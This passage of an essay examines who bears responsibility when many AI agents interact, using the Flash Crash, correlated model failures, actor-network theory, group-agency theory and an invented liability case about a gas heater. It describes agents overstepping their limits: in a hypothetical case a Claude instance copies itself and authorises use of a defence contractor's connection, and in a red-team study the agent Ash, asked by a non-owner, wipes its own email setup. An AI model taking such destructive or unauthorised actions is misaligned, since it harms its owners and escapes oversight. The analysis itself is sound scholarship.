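A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that people could check what was happening. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but that afternoon a great many systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms then withdrew completely, and others went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. With few real buyers and sellers left, some orders met placeholder quotes, which firms post far from the market price because they are required to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator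 later cancelled the worst of these trades, more than 20,000 in all.

The crash had both of Perrow's properties. The investor's program and the high-frequency traders' limits on their holdings interacted in a way nobody had planned, and the worst of the fall was over before a person could have understood it. High-reliability research fits the crash less well. The firms were cautious and gave their staff discretion, roughly as that research would advise, but their uncoordinated caution made the second crisis worse. Defenders of the research could fairly reply that a stock market is not a single organisation.

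People still disagree about the cause. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two regulators, concluded that "there was no one culprit". *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used trading records to show that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The exchange defended the investor, whose 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume. In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the same market with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Those orders may have helped set off the fall. An accident can therefore depend on how the parts of a system interact and still involve someone who did wrong.

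### When separate agents fail together

The damage on 6 May came from many trading firms withdrawing at once; one firm's withdrawal would hardly have mattered. AI agents may be more prone to this kind of simultaneous reaction because many deployers build on the same few models, or on models trained in similar ways.

Suppose that 20 agents acting for buyers each have a 10 percent chance of leaving a market on a bad day. On average, two leave. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 leave is $0.1^{20}$, which is effectively zero. If they are copies that respond identically to the same news, that chance is 10 percent. Testing a single agent would not distinguish the two cases, because its chance of leaving is 10 percent in both.

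Most real groups would fall somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the share of $n$ agents that fail varies as much as it would among

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10. Adding more agents barely helps, because the figure can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$ for agents in real use. The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from people's conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. They converted every answer to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close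 the answers were. A score near 0 means that two texts have little in common, and 1 is the maximum.

In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

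Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. They also object that nobody measured how varied people's answers would be, and people have long compared time to a river.

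The missing human comparison matters a lot for claims about creativity, but less for concerns about joint failure. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the 43 models' metaphors for time, 90.2 percent of the 2,150 answers used a river. If nine in ten trading agents decided to sell on the same news, that would still be worrying even if nine in ten people might have done the same.

However, the models in both studies only wrote short texts, with nothing at stake and no way to respond to one another. Similar wording is also a poor measure of similar conduct. Two trading plans can be worded almost identically but differ in the size of the order, and two very different texts can both end in a decision to sell. The naming-game benchmark is closer to a test of conduct because its agents made choices that affected one another, but the agents in each group shared a model, so it provides little evidence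 about groups of agents built on different models. A better test would put models from several developers in the same situation, let them act, and count how often they make the same serious mistake.

A deployer can reduce the similarity somewhat by varying its agents' instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

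Variety among agents is not a complete remedy. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe an imagined electricity grid whose trading agents could produce harmful patterns, including herding, in which agents move together, and chaotic prices, which they attribute to agents of different kinds. Because the scenario is imagined, it shows what could happen but not how often. The booksellers, however, are a real example of trouble between different rules, and the Flash Crash involved trouble from both different and similar rules. A volume-driven seller met fast traders with small inventories, and then many firms' similar safety pauses emptied the market. Mixing models to prevent herding could therefore create a new feedback loop, so a deployer would have to test the mixture.

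### Leaders that nobody appointed

Some participants can also have far more influence than others without anyone having put them in charge. In the worst 14 seconds of the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all E-Mini trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. Slower traders then had to accept a worse price. The fast firms owed this advantage to their technology.

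An AI agent's influence over other agents can extend to assigning them work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated on joint projects of their own, with some agents assigning work to others. An organisation chart would have shown the agents as equals under OpenAI, which would have poorly described what they were doing.

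Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, distinguishes two ways a group can act together without an appointed leader. In a swarm, each member responds to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. In what Morris calls a tribe, members share norms, ideals and institutions, which can support more ambitious cooperation. A swarm can have almost no hierarchy, whereas shared norms can give some members of a tribe higher status than others. But leaders can also emerge without a tribe, from a simple rule about whom to ask for help.

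Suppose 1,000 identical agents join a group one at a time, and each newcomer asks one existing member for help. If newcomers choose at random, the first member ends up with about 7 contacts on average. If a member's chance of being chosen is instead proportional to the number of contacts it already has, as in Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert's 1999 model of growing networks, the first member ends up with about 36, while roughly two-thirds of the group have only one. Because the agents are identical, the first member's advantage comes only from arriving first. An agent could also gain influence by being stubborn, like the single committed agent that changed a whole group's convention in the naming game.

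A leader of this kind cannot stop the other agents, and they can ignore it, so it is not a central controller. It may still be what Callon calls an obligatory passage point if most requests and answers go through it. Anyone studying how a group of agents is organised should therefore look at records of who asks, who answers and whose suggestions others act on.

A leader can make intervention easier for a deployer that owns all the agents, since correcting one agent may change what hundreds of others do. But if the deployer removes the best-connected agent and newcomers keep choosing in the same way, another agent will gradually take its place. A leader also undoes much of the benefit of using different models. Agents built on ten different models might seldom make the same mistake independently, but they can all make it at once if they follow the same agent's instructions.

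## Whether a network account can assign responsibility

No one is obviously to blame for a leader that nobody appointed, or for a price that two harmless rules produced together. Actor-network theorists have addressed responsibility in such cases, and Latour's best-known discussion of it is about a person with a gun.

### The person and the gun

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour starts from two American slogans. Gun control campaigners say that guns kill people, meaning that having a gun can turn an angry citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people and guns don't, because a gun is a neutral tool and a killer without one would only have been slower and messier.

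Latour thinks both sides are wrong to treat the person and the gun as fixed before they come together. Suppose someone wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, and picks up a gun. They may do what they had planned, as the NRA's account implies, or they may drift into doing what the gun is for. More often, Latour thinks, a new goal appears that belonged to neither. For example, someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The actor is then a combination, a "citizen-gun", and Latour concludes that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants".

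"Shared" could mean that every actant helped cause the killing, or that every actant deserves some of the blame. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the idea of responsibility overlaps with both causality and blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes.

The causal reading is plausible. Latour says that flying is a property of a whole association, including planes, airports, launch pads and ticket counters, so it is the US Air Force that flies and not a B-52. He also allows that one actor can be the prime mover. But people would not blame a ticket counter for a plane crash, even though it belongs to the association that flies.

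Reading "shared" as shared blame runs into two problems. First, blame normally makes sense only for someone who can understand it and respond, and according to *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, something can be an actant without the autonomy that moral theories usually rely on. Second, a person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. If two people push a third off a bridge, each is fully to blame. So adding the gun to the list of causes does not reduce the gunman's blame, though it may draw attention to the dealer who sold the gun.

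It matters a lot who lists the actors in a network. Latour points out that one could redescribe the gunman as "a class of unemployed loiterers", or the gun as something the gun lobby puts into children's hands. These descriptions point to different culprits, and his theory gives no reason to prefer one. A company facing a lawsuit would certainly prefer a description that blames someone else, and AIhub warns that mistaking functional independence for moral agency helps to deflect responsibility.

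AI systems make for even longer lists. Amazon once built a machine-learning system to rate job applicants, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon eventually gave up on it. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, name eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm:

- the AI system itself
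- its users
- the managers who adopted it
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people who provided the training data
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithm

All eight contribute causally, but the people behind the training data often don't know it. Fritz and colleagues recommend describing the machine's causal role separately and reserving moral agency for humans. An investigator could then use Latour's full list of causes without assuming that everything on it is to blame.

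### The argument that no one is responsible

Even with causes and blame kept apart, someone might conclude that nobody is to blame for what a network does:

1. The network as a whole produced the outcome.
2. No participant controlled or foresaw it.
3. People answer only for what they controlled or could foresee.
4. So no participant answers for it.

Not foreseeing an outcome is different from being unable to foresee it. A driver reading a message doesn't foresee the crash, but could have. The argument works only if nobody could have foreseen the outcome, which is much harder to show than that nobody did.

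It is often correct to say that the whole network produced an outcome, but individuals may still have contributed to it. Their contributions are difficult to assess when removing any one participant would have changed nothing. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives the example of a majority vote. Suppose a board votes 7 to 2 to remove the spending limits on the company's AI agents. None of the seven could have changed the result alone, so none of them counts as a contributor if contributing means making the difference. List mentions a subtler test, under which a person contributed if their act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough for the outcome. Any five of their votes were enough, and each vote is necessary to a set of five that includes it, so all seven members contributed.

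The same test would pick out each firm that withdrew during the Flash Crash, even if the market would still have emptied had that firm stayed. But the test only establishes causal contribution. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* compares seven simple candidates for a necessary condition of moral responsibility, and causal contribution is one of them.

Whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome depends on how precisely one describes it. Anyone who tells a program to mark up a competitor's price, with no upper limit, could work out that the result might become absurd, even though nobody could have predicted the exact price that *The Making of a Fly* would reach. A seller also cannot predict the exact price that several pricing agents will settle on. But since Calvano and colleagues published their results in 2020, it has been hard for a seller to claim to be surprised that such programs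 can keep prices high without being told to.

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot be responsible for what the machines do, because they cannot in principle predict it. List disagrees that unpredictability alone excuses them. He seems right, because anyone who releases a machine knowing its behaviour is unpredictable already knows something important about the risk.

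The opposite mistake is to describe outcomes so loosely that every disaster counts as foreseeable. A reasonable test is whether the foreseeable kind of outcome was specific enough to suggest a precaution that the person could have taken without undue burden. For example, a deployer who foresees that a price may run away can cap it, but knowing only that something may go wrong suggests no precaution except not using software. By this test, a deployer in 2023 could hardly have foreseen the bias in the naming game, which appeared only after particular histories, but a deployer today could, because running a whole group of agents before release is now an obvious precaution.

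The principle that people answer only for what they controlled or could foresee is plausible if "answer for" means taking the blame. It can also mean owing an explanation or having to put things right, and those duties often come with a role. After the pile-up in fog, the head of the roads authority would owe an explanation even if a technician had switched off the warning signs without telling anyone.

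List thinks that people bear responsibility for the actions of an organisation or an AI system to the extent that they carried out those actions (as operators and managers do), authorised them (as owners, directors and regulators do) or designed the organisation or system. These roles bring duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing a system, monitoring it and keeping a way to stop it. Neglecting these duties is a fault within the person's control, even if the resulting harm wasn't. So even someone who accepts the principle in its strict form can blame an operator who never looked at the logs.

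Sometimes, though, everyone has done their duty. List imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by an unusual coincidence of pedestrian traffic that nobody could have foreseen. The pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly, so no one is responsible, and no responsibility has been left unassigned. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* supports a similar conclusion about people who each reasonably see themselves as facing a competitive problem. The result may be tragic, but there is no blame that belongs to the group and not to its members.

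The cases in between, where many people are slightly at fault and the harm is enormous, are more troubling. A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone suffers harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. List also counts partial gaps, in which some people are responsible but their combined responsibility seems much too small.

### Who pays for a stable network

Critics of actor-network theory have a more basic complaint, that its proponents hardly ask who gets hurt. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star made this point in 1991 with an example from McDonald's. She was allergic to onions, and a hamburger without them took so long to arrive that it was quicker to order the standard one and scrape the onions off. The restaurant's network was stable for most customers, but Star wanted researchers to ask who such a network burdens. In 1993 the political theorist Langdon Winner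 complained that studies of how technologies develop neglected the technologies' consequences and the people who had no say in the design.

Star's question applies well to the pricing experiments. A researcher who mapped how sellers' agents respond to each other would find a stable arrangement in which each seller does well. Customers pay for this arrangement, but they would appear on the map only as a source of demand.

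Whittle and Spicer (2008), in *Is Actor Network Theory Critique?*, apply such objections to the theory's use in studying organisations. They say it favours the victors because it follows whoever builds the network, and that it treats everyone as starting on the same level, although some people have far more power than others to recruit allies. They also say it provides no moral ground for distinguishing coercion, corruption and intimidation from persuasion and reward.

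That last objection matters most for responsibility, since blame often depends on whether people were persuaded or coerced. In Callon's vocabulary, the researchers at St Brieuc "enrolled" the fishermen's delegates by showing them graphs of the shrinking stock. The same word would apply if the researchers had threatened to sink the fishermen's boats. *What has become of critique* adds that a vocabulary stressing the fluidity of social arrangements is poorly suited to an era of persistent, growing inequality.

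Defenders of actor-network theory reply that tracing a network is a way of criticising it. Doolin and Lowe make this claim in the title of *To Reveal Is to Critique*, and they regard the theory as an important addition to critical research. Latour gives them some support, since he treats even a head office as a small, local place. He calls such places "oligoptica", a play on the all-seeing panopticon. Instead of blaming "the market" for a price, which leaves nobody to question, someone can trace the ties to a particular office, spreadsheet or program.

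Tracing connections is a good reply to the charge that the theory hides power, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging what it uncovers. In Project Deal, it would have shown that some sellers got less for the same goods because a weaker model represented them. Whether this was unfair depends on what people are owed in a bargain, which can't be determined by tracing connections.

A critic can still use such studies by bringing a moral standard from elsewhere. Whittle and Spicer accept that the theory is valuable for detailed empirical work, and they go too far if they mean that these studies are of no use to a critic. Air accident investigators work in a similar way. International rules direct them to find causes so that others can prevent future crashes, not to assign blame, but their reports are still useful to anyone who does want to assign it.

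### Floridi's responsibility without fault

One way to bring in a standard is to stop looking for fault. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) examines harm that arises from actions that are each morally neutral. He points out that intentions don't add up the way causes do. If Alice and Bob intend different things and their actions together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that they intended the disaster. An ethics that starts from intentions will therefore find nobody responsible. Floridi starts from the people or things the actions affect, and asks whether they end up better or worse off.

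He models his procedure on *back propagation*, the method by which software trains a neural network, working backwards from an error to the connections that produced it. It has five steps:

1. Identify the outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible by default, whatever it intended.
4. Correct the outcome, excusing any agent that can show it was not involved.
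5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The agents can be people, programs or teams that combine the two, as long as they regulate their own actions to some extent, interact and can learn. The responsibility belongs to each agent separately, never to the network as such.

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. Dutch law also allows up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to do so.

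The rulings differ because some parties could have corrected the situation more easily than others. Assigning responsibility on that basis looks like a better principle than Floridi's default of holding everyone fully responsible. It is also closer to real back propagation, which adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error. Floridi accepts that responsibility could vary with an agent's ability to avoid the outcome, as a middle course between the two rulings. The Amazon booksellers were like the cyclists, since either bookseller could have stopped the spiral with a price cap. A small firm that withdrew during the Flash Crash was more like one of the first three boats.

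Floridi concedes that it can be unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented, and says some cases are simply tragic in this way. In others, he thinks the unfairness is at least partly offset if the rule is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Dutch cyclists know that they will all pay, so each has a reason to watch the others.

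But cyclists can see who is riding beside them, and they can brake. A deployer whose agent trades on the open internet may not know whose agents it is dealing with, and will know even less about their dealings with third parties. It would bear full responsibility but have no way to put pressure on anyone else, so its only safe choice might be not to deploy its agent. Floridi acknowledges a similar problem. Cautious cyclists may stop riding in pairs, while reckless ones rely on everyone else's caution, and the same fear of being held responsible could stifle innovation.

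It is also unclear whether he is still talking about moral responsibility. He describes the agents in the network as open to blame and praise, but later says that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. The later description fits the proposal better, since a seller can have a duty to help stop a price spiral without deserving any blame for it. On this reading, the proposal provides a sensible default for who has to act but doesn't settle who is to blame.

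### Groups that can bear responsibility

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, keep the idea of fault but argue that some groups can be at fault in their own right. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law assigned nobody a degree of responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. If the law had treated the company itself as a responsible agent, it could have held it to account for its terrible procedures.

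List is careful to say that this would not be a good enough reason by itself. People would like somebody to be responsible for the damage after a hurricane too, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. A group has to be the right kind of thing. To be an agent at all, it needs some representation of its surroundings, goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. This is a low bar, and List accepts that even a thermostat can meet it. To be fit to bear responsibility, an agent must meet three further conditions:

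- **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and act on those judgements.
- **Information.** It has, or can reasonably get, what it needs to make those judgements.
- **Control.** It can choose between its options.

A company can meet these conditions through its board, its compliance department and perhaps an ethics committee. An outsider can then challenge the company with reasons and get reasons back, which makes the company what Pettit calls "conversable".

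List uses a court of three judges to show why a group's responsibility may not always divide up among its members. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if the defendant did the thing in question, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks that two of these conditions are met, but each rejects a different one, so each thinks that the defendant is not liable. But if the court votes on each condition separately, all three pass by two to one, and the court finds the defendant liable even though no judge agrees with that verdict.

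An insurer's claims pipeline could behave in the same way. Suppose three agents vote on whether the policy was in force, whether the loss occurred and whether the policy covers it. The pipeline could pay a claim that each agent, deciding alone, would have refused. Someone who inspected the agents one by one for the source of the mistake would find none that would have approved the payment.

List proposes that regulators license powerful organisations only if those organisations are fit to bear responsibility. For AI systems in high-stakes settings, he would accept either a system that is itself fit or legal representatives who take on the responsibility. He sees no barrier in principle to an AI system that reasons about right and wrong, although he wrote in 2021 that existing systems did not yet qualify. *Moral zombies* disagrees, arguing that algorithms are not moral agents because they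 lack the self-governance and responsiveness to reasons that moral agency requires.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. He adds that assigning responsibility to representatives fills a gap in responsibility only if there are independent reasons to hold those people or groups responsible. This seems correct, and it means List's proposal would rely mainly on the representatives, whether or not machines ever become moral agents.

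### Whether a swarm qualifies

In October 2026 the Google DeepMind researcher Matija Franklin asked List about swarms of AI agents, in an interview that appeared as Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026). List said that a crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties but is not a group agent, because only a suitably organised collective can meet the conditions. Applying his conditions to several groups gives quite different results:

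| Group | Does it have goals of its own? | Can it judge its own conduct as a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in a stampede | No | No |
| A ferry company | Yes | Yes, if it has working procedures for this |
| One insurer's claims pipeline | Yes, the ones the insurer gave it | Only if the insurer builds in such a check |
| Pricing agents of rival sellers | No, each pursues its own seller's profit | No |
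| The OpenAI agents that METR investigated | Possibly | Nothing in their division of labour shows it |

List's argument for treating groups as real agents applies only where nobody can explain a group's behaviour without doing so. The pricing agents do not meet this condition. They punish price cuts and so behave as if the group wanted high prices, but each agent's separate pursuit of profit is enough to explain this behaviour.

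The OpenAI agents are harder to classify. Their joint projects and division of labour required much more organisation than a crowd has, and a good explanation of what happened might have to mention the group's aims. However, List distinguishes a group agent from individuals who merely carry out a shared plan, such as people moving furniture downstairs together. To be a moral agent, the group would also need some way to consider whether a project was permissible and to drop it if it wasn't, which dividing up tasks doesn't require.

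A group can also perform impressively without being an agent. List describes a 1990s study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller invented a student who answered each multiple-choice question with the most common answer in the class. This student did far better than the real students did on average. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But the imaginary student has no goals, so a swarm that solves hard problems by pooling answers might not be a group agent either.

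Group responsibility therefore helps least when agents of many deployers meet on the open internet, which is where individual responsibility is most likely to fall short. Those agents are too loosely organised to bear responsibility as a group. When one insurer owns all the agents, the insurer is already an organisation that can bear responsibility, so there is little reason to blame its swarm. A marketplace lies in between. The sellers' agents don't form a group agent, but the operator designed the market and authorised them to trade there, and List's roles cover both acts.

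Penalties are another problem. List observes that a court can strip a corporation of its assets, and asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. Giving AI systems their own assets might not help. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If each were a legal person with limited liability, an owner could spread its business over many of them, each holding very few assets. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Calling the swarm responsible would not help that person unless an identifiable owner or operator had to pay for the damage and change how the agents work.

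## Who answers when agents of different deployers interact

When agents from several deployers together harm a person, that person needs someone to explain what happened and often someone to pay for the harm. Each deployer may truthfully say that its agent followed instructions and that the harm came from how the other agents responded.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and added that people often make the problem worse by blaming the computer. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the same problem with AI agents, because different companies design an agent's parts, make the agent available and put it to use.

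When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to find out who is responsible. In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible, so even an investigator who knew everything would find no one. Matthias thinks learning machines create such gaps, but not everyone agrees. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) mentions Peter Königs, who questions whether the gaps are a genuine problem, and Daniel Tigard, who looks ahead to correcting what went wrong. John Danaher describes a narrower "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but nobody deserves it. These views conflict less than they seem, since somebody can have a duty to repair the damage even if nobody deserves punishment.

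A third possibility is that the blame lands on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers.

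*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a good test for telling a fair duty from a crumple zone. Under this test, a role's duties should be clear, suited to the context, proportionate, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Expecting someone to take instant control of an autonomous vehicle fails the test because people can't do it.

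### A heater without an alarm

An invented case shows how these problems arise together. A landlord needs twelve portable gas heaters for some rented cottages and sends an AI agent to an online marketplace. Three agents matter, and each has a different deployer:

- The **landlord's agent** must buy the highest-ranked heater that costs less than £90 and arrives by Friday.
- The **seller's agent** must increase profit. It may change the price and what comes in the box, as long as the listing is accurate and lawful.
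- The **marketplace's ranking agent** must put the listings that are most likely to sell at the top.

The seller used to include a carbon monoxide alarm with the heater and charge £95. Its agent tries selling the heater for £79, with the alarm as an optional extra. Many buyers' agents have price limits, so sales rise and the ranking agent moves the listing up. Rival sellers' agents respond by dropping their own alarms. After three weeks, no heater on the first page comes with an alarm.

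The landlord's agent then orders twelve heaters. Its software asks the caretaker to confirm the quantity, price and delivery date, but doesn't list what is in the box. He confirms, and puts one heater in each cottage. In one cottage, an air vent is blocked. The heater burns badly, and carbon monoxide poisons the tenant in her sleep because there is no alarm to wake her.

Suppose the heater met every safety standard and no law required an alarm. All three agents stayed within their instructions, and the tenant had no part in the sale.

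### What the tenant would have to prove

A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm, though the details vary by country. The tenant has at least five possible defendants.

| Possible defendant | What she must show | Records she needs | Can she reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
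| Landlord | A careful landlord would have checked the vents or supplied an alarm | The agent's instructions, the order, inspection reports | Yes, through the lease |
| Seller | It owed care to people who never bought from it, and dropping the alarm was careless | Old versions of the listing, the agent's reasons for the change | Only if it has a real name, an address and some money |
| Marketplace | It should have noticed that its ranking rewarded heaters without alarms, and had a duty to act | Past rankings, sales data, internal tests | Yes, but the evidence is inside the company |
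| Developers of the models | A model was defective, or they failed to warn of a known danger | Which version ran, and its test results | Perhaps, if she can learn which models the agents used |
| Caretaker | He should have noticed the vent or the missing alarm | The confirmation screen, his training and duties | Yes, but he probably can't pay |

The tenant's best chance of compensation is a claim against the landlord. It is widely known that gas heaters can produce carbon monoxide, and a landlord who supplies one can easily check the vent. The claim might succeed without any mention of AI, because it would rest on the lease and not on the landlord's agent having contributed more than the others. If the landlord had no insurance and no money, the tenant would have to seek compensation from strangers.

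The seller can argue that it made no difference. If it had kept the alarm in the box, the landlord's agent would have bought another seller's heater without one. List's seven board members raised the same difficulty, because none of their votes was decisive. Porter and colleagues recommend the test that settled that case, usually called the *NESS test* (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, the sale of this particular heater counts as a cause. It is much less clear whether the seller was careless, because selling a lawful heater and a separate alarm is ordinary business.

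The marketplace was best placed to see the pattern. A seller sees its own sales and some of its rivals' listings, but the marketplace could see alarms disappearing from the whole category while its ranking favored heaters without them. It could have made an exception for safety equipment at little expense. But it neither made nor sold the heater, and the tenant would have to persuade a court that it owed her a duty of care.

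The caretaker is the likely crumple zone, because his name is on the confirmation and a hurried investigator could easily conclude that a human approved the order. Porter and colleagues' criteria count against blaming him for the missing alarm, since he could not have known about it from the screen. His responsibility for the vent depends on whether checking vents was part of his job.

All this assumes that she can get the records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one a way for people to challenge it. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, so the count can't show how often such controls are missing. It does suggest that designers have thought more about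 the operator who wants to know what happened than about an outsider who wants it put right. The tenant might not even know that agents were involved.

### Agency law and its limits

*Agency law* deals with people who act on behalf of others, called *principals*. An estate agent, for example, sells a house for its owner. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because the law requires both agent and principal to be legal persons. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a guide for new rules and doesn't suggest that courts could apply it directly.

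He draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. It makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's authority or the principal approved it afterwards. It also makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. An equivalent of the first rule wouldn't help the tenant, since buying a lawful heater isn't wrongful. An equivalent of the second might, because she could argue that the landlord was careless to send out an agent that considered only rank, price and delivery date, or that the seller was careless to let its agent remove safety equipment without review.

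Both routes have weaknesses when the agent is an AI system:

- **Control.** A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control it has. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their AI systems.
- **Foreseeability.** A principal is negligent only if harm was foreseeably likely. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable.
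- **Helpers.** A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Some AI agents create further agents whenever this helps with a task.

Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The marketplace would then bear much more of the cost than under a test of who was closest to the tenant. This seems a better rule for interacting agents, although it would encourage victims to sue whichever company was richest.

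A more basic limit is that agency law links each agent only to its own principal. The landlord, the seller and the marketplace are not one another's principals, so agency law doesn't determine how they should divide responsibility for a harm that arose from how their agents responded to each other. Many legal systems address this with *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any defendant responsible for an indivisible harm. That defendant can then usually seek contributions from the others. But the tenant must first establish that at least one of them is liable.

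### Working out which agent did it

In the heater case, everyone at least knows whose agent is whose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, set in 2030, in which nobody knows this. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on another company's model and work with a group of small open-source agents and the user's Alexa. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. An agent that identified itself as a version of Claude had authorised this, but no one admits to running it. The small open-source agents no longer exist.

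Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects every action by an AI agent to a human principal. *Thick* identification tells the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can penalise an agent directly and expect it to respond.

They propose to do both with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its actions would count in law only with its digital certificate, so each one could be traced to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself, because agents that control an A-corp have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly will lose their money and disappear.

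The thin part, which victims need most, is plausible, but the thick part depends on an untested prediction about how AI agents will manage property. An A-corp could also leave victims with little to collect if its owner gave it few assets, as Zucca warned about legal persons that cost almost nothing to create. Arbel and colleagues would let the law pursue owners who could reasonably have averted the harm, but a victim would then still have to prove that someone was careless. The heater case has the same problem, because even with perfect identification the tenant would have three names and no obvious wrongdoer.

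### Unclear responsibility in a live experiment

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports some disputes of this kind that arose in practice. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested and tried to mislead six AI agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and broad access to their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

In one case, a researcher gave a secret to Ash, an agent she did not own, and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It wiped its own email setup instead, after she had approved this twice, and its owner had to reinstall the setup. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

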